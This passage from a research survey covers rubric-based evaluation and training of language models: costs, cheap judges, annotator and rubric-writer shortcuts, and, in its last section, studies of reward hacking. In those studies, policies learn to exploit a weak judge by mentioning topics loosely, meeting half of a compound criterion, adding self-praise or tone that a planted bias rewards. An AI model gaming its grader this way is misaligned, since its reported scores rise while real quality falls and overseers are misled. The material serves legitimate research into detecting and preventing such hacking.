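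Comparisons suit answers that all cover the required points but differ in how well they do it, as the legal memos did, provided several people judge each pair and the better answers aren't simply the longer ones. They can also work well for choosing among complete attempts at a long task. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, had an AI judge pick the best of three models' attempts at each task. On a sample of 100 tasks, the judge's choices matched those of four finance experts with a kappa of 0.89. That is far above the physicians' 0.36, but picking the best of three attempts by different models may be much easier than deciding whether a borderline answer meets a medical criterion. The figure also doesn't measure how reliably the judge applies the benchmark's own nine-part rubric.

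Plain ratings make most sense for quantities with a natural scale, such as the number of spelling mistakes. For anything else, Shah and colleagues suggest a small trial that collects a few judgements in each format on items whose true values are known, to see which format is less noisy. For chatbot answers, the legal experiment suggests including some good short answers and some bad long ones in the trial.

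## What do rubrics cost?

A developer pays to write a rubric's criteria and to have a judge apply them. The developer writes the criteria once per prompt and can reuse them in later training runs, but the judge must score every answer in every run. Writing usually costs far more than judging when experts write the criteria, but judging costs more when a model writes them. In that case, the obvious way to save money is to use a cheaper judge.

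### Writing the criteria

Some of the clearest published figures come from medicine. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for an AI system that turns recorded consultations into medical notes. For each case, a clinician read the transcript, picked the best and worst of several notes, and wrote criteria, typically five. The researchers accepted a rubric only if an AI judge, applying it three times, always scored the best note above the worst. The clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes per rubric. At an assumed $100 an hour, each rubric cost $29.50. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for the same cases for about two cents each.

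The researchers then used the rubrics to rank ten notes per case. For the first four versions of the system, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (a median tau of 0.47 to 0.57) more than with rankings from o3's rubrics (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, rankings from o3's rubrics agreed with those from a clinician's (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43). This is partly because the notes had improved until most scored near the maximum, which made them harder for anyone to rank. The two-cent rubrics were therefore good enough for ranking similar notes, but this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous omission as often as a clinician's would.

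Longer tasks cost much more. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took over 2,800 hours of human labour to produce 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third made a final check. The work took about 28 hours per question, or 65 minutes per criterion, including the time spent devising the questions. At $100 an hour, each question would cost about $2,800.

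One way to save expert time is to write a single rubric for a whole type of task. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) report in *ExpertLongBench* that experts needed over ten hours to write the rubric for summarizing legal cases. The same 26 items serve 100 cases, so the writing took about six minutes per case, though Chen and colleagues cite it as ten hours "per task". However, an item such as the remedy sought has a different right answer in every case, so the judge also needs an expert's summary of each case to check against. A complex case can take a lawyer more than ten hours to summarize.

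Experts' hourly rates also vary widely. In their legal experiment, Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from Snorkel AI at $125 an hour and that of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000. These rates are estimates, because much of the work was unpaid. At the higher rate, a rubric that takes 17.7 minutes would cost $295.

For 10,000 training prompts, rubrics would cost $295,000 at the clinicians' $29.50 each and $200 at o3's two cents. Chen and colleagues call expert writing both the "quality ceiling" and a "scalability wall". Experts can write a test with a few hundred or a few thousand questions, but few projects can afford to have them write rubrics for every prompt in a training set.

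### The price of one judgement

In the legal experiment, Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500 for 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about $16 per judgement. The comparisons took less than half as long as the rubric scores. If the same mix of lawyers did both, a comparison cost at most about $10.50 and a rubric score at least about $21, excluding the time spent writing the rubrics. Ordinary annotators judging short chatbot answers would be much cheaper.

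AI labels cost a tiny fraction of this. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o cost about $2.43 to check 500 science answers against their rubrics, or about half a cent per answer. This took 3,766 separate verdicts. Long documents cost more to check. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 27 cents per report, with around 300 criteria per report in the sample that people also checked.

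Human comparisons can be worth buying even when they are expensive, because a reward model trained on them can score answers to new prompts, as InstructGPT's did. A rubric written for one prompt can be used to score any number of answers to that prompt, but usually not answers to other prompts.

### An estimate for one training run

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 prompts and the policy writes 16 answers to each. A judge that checks each answer against the whole rubric in one call makes 160,000 calls. If each call uses 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input for the prompt, answer and rubric, and 500 tokens of output, the total is 320 million input tokens and 80 million output tokens.

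*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of two judges. GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 and $15. At these prices, 320 million input tokens and 80 million output tokens would cost $96 with GPT-4o-mini ($48 for input and $48 for output) and $2,160 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($960 and $1,200).

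Comparisons can cost much more, depending on whether the judge sees all 120 pairs of answers to a prompt or only the 15 that include a single anchor, and on whether it judges each pair in both orders. With the same token counts and prices, the costs are:

| Method | Judge calls | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score each answer | 160,000 | $96 | $2,160 |
| Compare with one anchor | 150,000 | $90 | $2,025 |
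| Compare with one anchor, both orders | 300,000 | $180 | $4,050 |
| Compare all pairs | 1,200,000 | $720 | $16,200 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | 2,400,000 | $1,440 | $32,400 |

The token counts are assumptions, and changing them can matter as much as changing the method. A comparison has to include a second answer, and if that adds 1,000 input tokens, the comparison figures rise by about a quarter. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict might write 2,000 tokens instead of 500, which would raise the total cost of scoring answers individually to $240 or $5,760. At the 27 cents per report in *DRBench Pro*, judging 160,000 research reports would cost over $43,000.

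Checking one criterion per call also costs more, because the judge has to reread the answer each time. With ten criteria, 1,800 input tokens and 50 output tokens per call, scoring would cost $480 or $9,840, about five times the original estimate for ten times as many calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, likewise found that costs rise much less steeply than the number of calls. The extra cost may be worth it, because asking questions separately nearly tripled GPT-4o's agreement with people in the InFoBench experiment by Huynh and colleagues.

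### Can a small judge do the work?

A developer can avoid these charges by running a small judge on its own computers. The August 2026 study *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of its two data sets has 1,500 science questions, each with two answers and an average of 7.5 criteria. GPT-4o labeled whether each answer met each criterion, and the small models had to reproduce those labels on 300 held-out questions.

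The researchers obtained verdicts in three ways. They asked the model to write a verdict, compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", or trained a probe on its internal activations. The scores are macro F1:

| Source of the verdict | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written verdict | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 0.449 | 0.756 |
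| Probe | 0.835 | 0.864 |

The small model's activations evidently contain much more information about the right verdict than its written answers do. The probe also needs little training data, reaching 0.805 with 100 labelled questions. It did less well on unfamiliar material, and its score fell to 0.741 on answers from two other families of models. In a separate test, a probe trained on science scored 0.718 on medical questions, against 0.782 for one trained on medicine.

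In GRPO training, using the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using the 8-billion-parameter model, which generated its verdicts as text, raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time (25 hours against 2.3). The whole run took only 1.26 times as long, because many judge calls ran at once and the other parts of training took the same time in both runs.

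GPT-4o graded the final policies, which probably favours a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained by the larger judge. The 8-billion-parameter probe, however, trained a worse policy than the same model's written verdicts did. The study shows that a very small judge can work, but a developer would still need to test each judge in training.

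Rao and Callison-Burch tested another cheap option, "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive general-purpose models on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. Jev cost about 1.3 cents per 1,000 pairs, while the general-purpose models cost between 37 cents and $4.10. At those rates, checking 160,000 answers against ten criteria each would cost about $20 with Jev and $580 to $6,500 with the general-purpose models.

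On yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench, Jev matched the human verdict 77.1% of the time, and the general-purpose models 70.4% to 79.6% of the time. Criteria with several levels were harder for nearly every judge. On one set of ratings of chatbot answers, Jev was right 48.6% of the time, the best general-purpose model 54.6% and the Decider 63.1%, while always guessing the same level would have been right 60.0% of the time. A cheap judge therefore looks safest with yes-or-no criteria.

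### What extra computation buys

Rubrics have a reputation for taking a lot of computation to apply, partly because of a mistake. Chen and colleagues cite *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that rubric guidance brought only marginal improvement while using more than eight times the computation. That paper reports the eightfold figure for putting seven worked examples in the judge's prompt, not for rubric guidance.

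Jayarao and colleagues had small Qwen models choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a test with four categories. For each subset of the test they wrote a short general rubric. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Judge | Hard chat | Safety | Average of all four categories | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 60.1% | 84.2% | 79.1% | 1× |
| Rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
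| Seven worked examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 78.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

The rubric helped slightly more than the worked examples and used less than a sixth of the computation. Reasoning did better on average, but the rubric gave the best result on safety. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because safety judgements depend on a specific policy, and their rubrics stated what a proper refusal contains and when refusing is wrong. A judge can't work out such a policy just by thinking longer. With the rubric, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) fell from 47.8% to 44.0% on safety, so a judge needs some ability before written criteria help.

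Paying for a larger model brings diminishing returns. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested how well models judge the individual steps of AI agents that operate a computer. With maximum reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.6 model scored 75.7, the middle one 80.9 and the largest 82.0. A smaller model given more time to reason was often both better and cheaper than a larger one given less. But more reasoning made the two larger models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible.

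### Why the cheap choice matters

*Rubric Dropout* splits grading between a cheaper judge and a stronger one, as developers typically do. GPT-4o-mini graded all 16 answers to every training prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose input tokens cost 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test prompts every 20 steps. The researchers say they did this because, like practitioners, they could afford only the cheaper judge at every step. With the token counts assumed earlier, having the stronger judge grade 1,000 answers every 20 steps of a 600-step run would cost about $405.

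The policy therefore learns from the cheaper, weaker judge's scores, including its mistakes, thousands of times over. The stronger judge's scores don't affect the reward, but they can show the developer that something has gone wrong. In these experiments, they fell while the weaker judge's scores kept rising.

Even that warning depends on the two judges making different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the inexpensive general-purpose models repeated Jev's most confident errors 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too. A developer who pays only for a stronger AI judge may therefore miss faults that a small sample of human verdicts would reveal.

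## How do annotators and rubric writers meet the form without the intent?

Human verdicts can reveal an AI judge's mistakes only if the people giving them apply the criteria. An annotator can tick every box in a rubric without applying its criteria, and a rubric writer can follow the rules for writing rubrics and still reward the wrong answers. The evidence on annotators comes mostly from essay marking, psychology and other kinds of paid online work. Direct evidence on rubric writers is thin, and much of it is workers' own accounts.

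### Annotators who fill in the form

Examiners often form a view of a whole essay before they turn to the criteria. For *Assessment Criteria in a Large-Scale Writing Test* (2002), Tom Lumley had four experienced examiners think aloud while marking 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They tried to keep to the wording of the scales, but their first impression of a text still strongly influenced its marks.

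Some AI training projects make this habit part of the job. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay co-published by WIRED, Fowler (2026) describes eight months of short contracts as an AI trainer. On the first project she describes, she graded a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 and had to justify each grade, preferably by copying text word for word from the scoring guidelines. Such a justification shows which guideline fits the grade, but not what led to it. If annotators treat a rubric the same way, the developer gets one overall rating recorded as several separate scores.

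Still, criteria influence people who take them seriously. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators judge 100 items from RubricBench, the annotators chose the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with model-written ones. If they had been filling in the criteria to support a first impression, who wrote the rubric would hardly have mattered.

One strong quality can also raise the marks for all the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two recorded interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent more, though these were the same in both. The students denied that liking him had affected those ratings.

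In the ibuprofen example, an annotator impressed by B's thoroughness might mark it as free of false doses. B's score would rise from 0.71 to 1.00 and overtake A's 0.86, because thoroughness would count a second time, through the item on doses. Bansal and colleagues noticed a related pattern in some of their pairs. People rated the denser answer higher when they judged each answer alone, but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. The researchers didn't test for a halo effect, and accuracy may be harder to assess without a second answer to compare.

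Annotators can save effort by giving nearly everything the same mark. Survey researchers call this kind of shortcut satisficing. In the same study, about 80% of answers received more than 4 out of 7. People gave a large share of answers a 7, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. The high human ratings may reflect generosity rather than carelessness. With a rubric, a careless annotator might say yes to every positive item. If that person grades every answer, the ranking loses information, but if a careful annotator grades answer A and the careless one grades answer B, the ranking becomes unfair to answer A.

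Other annotators hand the work to a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants from the research platform Prolific admitted using one to answer open-ended survey questions.

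Both studies involved writing, where a chatbot saves more effort than it does on a yes-or-no question, so the rate for rubric work could be quite different. Still, a spokeswoman for Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, said that some had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs (Tangermann, 2026, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*). The developer then pays for a human check but gets a second AI judge, which may have the same biases as the first.

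### Writers who need their rubric accepted

A rubric on which the model already gets full marks provides no training signal, so developers look for questions the model can't answer well. *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, reports that AI labs sometimes want rubrics only for prompts their model fails, which workers call "stumpers". In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) used a similar rule for a medical benchmark, keeping a task only if three leading models averaged below 0.60 on its rubric.

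A writer can satisfy such a rule by adding obscure criteria to the rubric instead of making the question harder. Suppose a model's answer to the ibuprofen question, answer A, earns 8 of the 10 positive points, or 0.80, so the task fails the test. The writer then adds a 5-point criterion, "names the enzyme that ibuprofen blocks". The same answer now scores 8/15, or 0.53, so the task qualifies. If a developer trains on this rubric, an answer that names the risk and the enzyme but doesn't tell the user to ask a pharmacist will score 10/15 and beat A.

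Low scores under such a rule are hard to interpret, as the results from Ismail and colleagues show. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 highest-weighted criteria, and the researchers conclude that models most often miss what matters most to patients. But 33 of the 55 came from a single obstetric task, on which the models scored between 0.07 and 0.12. On the other four tasks, all three models missed the same 22 of 70 of these criteria, or 31%.

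One missed criterion required a statement that asthma is a *relative* reason to avoid labetalol, meaning that doctors should weigh the risk against the benefit. The models had ruled the drug out. The distinction may well be vital, as the researchers argue, but we can't tell from the score alone whether a case is hard or the rubric follows one clinician's plan too closely. The highest weight also went to 59% of all the criteria, which together carry 70% of the points, so it does little to distinguish the most important ones. Nothing in the paper suggests that the clinicians shaped their rubrics to get under the threshold.

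Writers may have the opposite reason to add trivial items. Projects such as ProfBench set a target range for the number of criteria, and a writer who runs out of substantive criteria can reach it with items on headings and layout. Under GRPO, these items do the most damage when the rubric also has criteria that no answer meets. If four answers fail all the hard criteria and score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.60. If the extra 0.02 came from a heading, the policy learns to add headings.

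Basing the criteria on one favoured answer causes other distortions. The first Mercor project in *You Could Be Next* had workers write a prompt, then an ideal response, then a checklist defining that response. Ismail and colleagues also built their rubrics from a clinician's "golden answer". Starting from one answer gives the rubric writer something concrete to work from, but an equally good answer that takes a different approach will lose points.

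Wang and colleagues see the same fault in DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark with model-written criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the benchmark's criteria and reference answers, then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of the four scales. Gemini may also have been good at the tasks, but the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

*Rubricon* includes two rules in its instructions to a model that revises rubrics. The model must not write a criterion that only one of several valid methods can pass. It must also be wary of requiring a specific name, number or quotation that the prompt neither gives nor implies, because a judge that checks only whether the detail is present would accept an invented one.

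Published accounts describe the pressure on human writers, but not how often those writers do any of this. A retail expert in *You Could Be Next* had her target time for each task cut from eight hours to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

The pressure to write obscure criteria also grows as models improve, because fair questions make them fail less often. Palazzolo (2025), in The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, interviewed an expert who could write three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. *You Could Be Next* describes a linguist, possibly the same person, who by late 2025 was lucky to complete one rubric a week.

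### How well do quality controls work?

Many expert projects have a second specialist review each rubric. In PRBench, independent experts endorsed nearly all the criteria. But when two experts used the rubrics to grade answers to 101 tasks, Akyürek and colleagues found that their agreement had a kappa of only 0.589. Experts evidently find it easier to approve a criterion than to agree on whether an answer meets it.

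Agreement was much higher on ProfBench, where two further specialists repeated 1,127 of the verdicts and the kappa was 0.912. But high agreement doesn't show that the criteria are worth checking. One of ProfBench's "reasoning" criteria for the investment memo requires it to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments in the world. Any reader can check whether the memo says this, and a memo can say it without any reasoning.

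Reviewing criteria one at a time can also miss damage to the rubric as a whole. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, researchers damaged rubrics on purpose and recorded how a set of quality measures changed. After they removed an average of about seven criteria per rubric, the remaining ones still looked good individually. When they merged separate criteria, which breaks a basic rule of rubric writing, the merged criteria looked more relevant than the originals.

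Workers may also start writing to please the reviewer. *I Work in Hollywood* describes a video-captioning project where reviewers graded annotators from 1 to 5 and sent back corrections such as changing "red" to "maroon". The standards seemed to keep shifting. Managers threatened to remove low scorers and recruited reviewers from the high scorers. This wasn't rubric work, but the same system in rubric work would favour people who share the reviewers' taste, whether or not that taste matches the developer's aims.

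Another control is the gold item, a test question with a known right answer. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark of factual completeness whose question writers had to score 95% on gold jobs before starting real work. Rubric writers had to score 90% on a quiz about the guidelines and attend two 45-minute training sessions, and reviewers then audited 10% of finished jobs.

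A writer who passes the quiz knows the rules but may not follow them under time pressure. If reviewers check one job in ten at random, a writer who submits four poor rubrics has a 66% chance of having none of them checked. For *Xpertbench* (2026), another benchmark of expert tasks, senior specialists spot-checked about 30% of tasks, which would reduce that chance to 24%. At least one other expert had also reviewed each rubric.

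A project can also drop annotators who disagree with their colleagues too often, but annotators can pass this test by guessing the majority's answer. In the HealthBench data, someone who said yes to everything without reading it would have matched a physician about 77% of the time, almost as often as another physician did.

Kappa detects that trick because a constant answer scores zero. It doesn't detect an annotator who guesses what others will choose on each item, for instance by assuming that they will like the longer answer. Two annotators who paste the question into the same chatbot will look especially reliable. A pharmacist who spots a wrong ibuprofen dose that two colleagues missed will get a lower agreement score despite being right.

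Ismail and colleagues instead used agreement with models, sending a verdict back to the clinician whenever at least two of three AI graders disagreed with it. The clinician had the final say, but they sent back only these verdicts, so any change moved the human labels towards the AI graders' majority. The AI graders' agreement with the clinicians, between 92.8% and 94.6%, may partly reflect this step.

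*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a procedure that gives annotators less reason to guess. When a criterion was ambiguous, they had to flag it instead of choosing a verdict. Two groups labelled the whole benchmark separately, and the researchers settled every disagreement by going back to the criterion and the evidence. This takes more work than counting votes, but a correct label can stand even if only one annotator chose it.

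Bans on AI help are common and hard to enforce. Mercor's contractors install software that monitors their computers, but the retail expert turned it off before consulting the chatbots. According to internal documents reported by Futurism, contractors on a Scale AI programme that trained Google's models in 2023 and 2024 submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT, and in many cases were still paid. That programme covered other expert data work, not specifically rubrics.

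A ban can still reduce the problem. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a later paper by Veselovsky and colleagues, about 30% of workers used a language model for a summarization task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

*Xpertbench* takes the opposite approach and has a model draft each rubric for an expert to rework. This makes the model's role explicit, but models tend to leave out unstated requirements, and an expert editing a plausible draft may not notice what is missing.

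Testing the finished rubric on a benchmark isn't enough to show that it works as intended. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that small, natural-looking edits to the rubric can shift a judge's preferences on other material while its benchmark scores hold steady.

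## How do models exploit the judge that applies the rubric?

A policy learns from its judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. Suppose none of a policy's four answers to the ibuprofen question explains how the drug raises blood pressure, but the judge credits one with the explanation because it mentions the kidneys. If the answers are otherwise equal, the policy becomes slightly more likely to mention the kidneys. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, the policy can learn to mention them routinely, without any intention to deceive.

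### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such mistakes. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same.

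A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers using the same prompts, rubrics and formula. The panel's verdicts never affected the reward. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from how they applied the criteria.

Before training, the researchers compared the verdicts of several candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on the starting model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. "Wrongly credited" below means the judge gave a yes where the panel's majority gave a no. Both error columns show errors as a share of all verdicts.

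| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Wrongly rejecting a criterion withholds a deserved reward, which mostly slows learning, while wrongly crediting one rewards the policy for something it hasn't done. Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were wrongly credited criteria, so it would probably be very easy to exploit. GPT-OSS-20B came within two points of the model six times its size, which suggests that a good judge doesn't have to be very large.

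The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel therefore matched the experts somewhat better than GPT-4o-mini did, but no better than GPT-OSS-120B. These figures give little reason to assume the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge. The check also used different rubrics, and answers from older GPT-4 models, so it only shows how well each model grades in general.

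### How much of the progress is false?

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts that it hadn't trained on. They looked only at criteria that the judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint, since these show what training has just changed. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

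Suppose the judge at one checkpoint credits the ibuprofen answer only for advising the user to ask a pharmacist. At the next checkpoint, it also credits the answer for naming the risk (weight 5), explaining how the drug raises blood pressure (3) and naming an alternative painkiller (2). All three panel members reject the explanation, and two of the three reject the painkiller, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The painkiller doesn't count because one panel member accepted it, so the measure tends to understate exploitation.

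| Run | Exploitation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end, most of the policy's apparent gains with the weak judge were false. The rate showed no upward trend with the strong judge, and some of the remaining 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes, because the panel and the strong judge performed similarly when compared with human experts.

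A judge with a 10% error rate in medicine could produce an exploitation rate of 39% so early because the starting model met few criteria. The panel scored it at about 25 out of 100. If the judge misses 7 of those 25 and wrongly credits 10 others, it gives 28 credits, of which 10 (36%) are wrong. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a judge's mistakes matter most when good answers are rare, as they are on the hard prompts that developers like to train on.

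The number of wrong credits grew, so the rise to 65% wasn't due only to a shortage of right ones as real gains ran out. The policy did improve for the first half of training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 over the same 250 steps and ended at 0.35. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept climbing until the end or very close to it, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

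HealthBench gave a check that didn't depend on the panel, with GPT-4.1 grading answers against physicians' rubrics:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 (the paper reports a quarter, but its scores don't support that figure). On tests graded by rubric, it still finished well above the starting model, with roughly 60% of the improvement that the strong judge produced. Judges without a rubric rated the trained policies less favorably, even those from the strong-judge runs, because the rubrics were incomplete.

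Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both reached higher panel scores than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. There was only one run of each kind, so small differences between runs may be chance.

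### Three ways to earn an undeserved yes

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and the panel's, and wrote one sentence on why the judge had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types of error, and a smaller model sorted the cases. The examples here are invented:

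| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compound criterion half met | 36.0% | "Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make the tablets less effective" | Only the warning about raised blood pressure |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | "Advises asking a pharmacist because the risk depends on the type of tablet" | "Ask your pharmacist first", with no reason |
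| Loose matching | 29.4% | "Explains that ibuprofen makes the kidneys retain salt and water" | "Ibuprofen can affect your kidneys" |

Nearly all errors of the first type (32.9% of all cases) occurred when a criterion required two things and the answer had only one. In the rest (3% of all cases), the answer gave too few items from a list. Rubric writers could prevent many of these errors by making each criterion test only one thing. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, already had instructions to say yes only if the answer met every part of a criterion, but it evidently didn't follow them reliably.

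Splitting criteria wouldn't help much with the second type. In half of these cases, the answer never made the required claim and the judge inferred it from the context. In most of the others, the answer made the claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A pharmacist reading "ask your pharmacist first" could supply the reason without thinking about it, and a capable language model acting as judge can do the same, then give the answer credit for a reason it didn't state.

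Loose matching is perhaps the most useful judge error for a policy to exploit. In 21.1% of all cases, the judge accepted an answer only because it was on the right topic. A policy that briefly mentions the kidneys, the heart, the stomach and the dose has several chances of a match without getting any of the details right. In the remaining 8%, the judge accepted a related but different concept.

The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was similar across both fields and both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of judging by rubric that are less severe in a stronger judge. That seems plausible, but models both explained the errors and sorted them, and a consistent bias in the sorting could make the mix look more uniform than it is.

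Another possible cause of the judge's errors is sending it the whole rubric in one call, since older judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they saw all of a checklist's questions together. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the expert-labelled medical answers. Grading each criterion separately changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points, so it probably wouldn't have prevented most of the errors.

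The policy never saw a rubric during training, and every test prompt had its own, so it couldn't have memorized the right items. It must have learned general habits that make a yes from the judge more likely. When the untrained model's instructions included the rubric for each medical question, the panel gave its answers 0.75. Without the rubric, training with the weak judge never got the policy above 0.38. The policy was therefore far from having learned what each rubric required, even while GPT-4o-mini's scores were still rising.

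### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once and nobody has a full list of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, called CHERRL, uses one judge to score the answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second judge to look for a particular feature. The reward is

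reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The rubric score is used to measure real quality, so hacking shows up when the total keeps rising while the rubric score levels off or falls.

The researchers tried four features: certain favoured words, a warm or polite tone, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. They tested each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions, for a total of eight set-ups. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its answers.

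The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were the warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are so rare in answers to such prompts that the policy hardly ever produced one and received the bonus for it. It might have found them in a longer run.

To date the start of hacking, the researchers looked for the first step at which two things were true. The average bonus had to pass a threshold, and the feature had to be common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. The start varied enormously:

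| Feature and prompts | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm tone, HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Favoured words, VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

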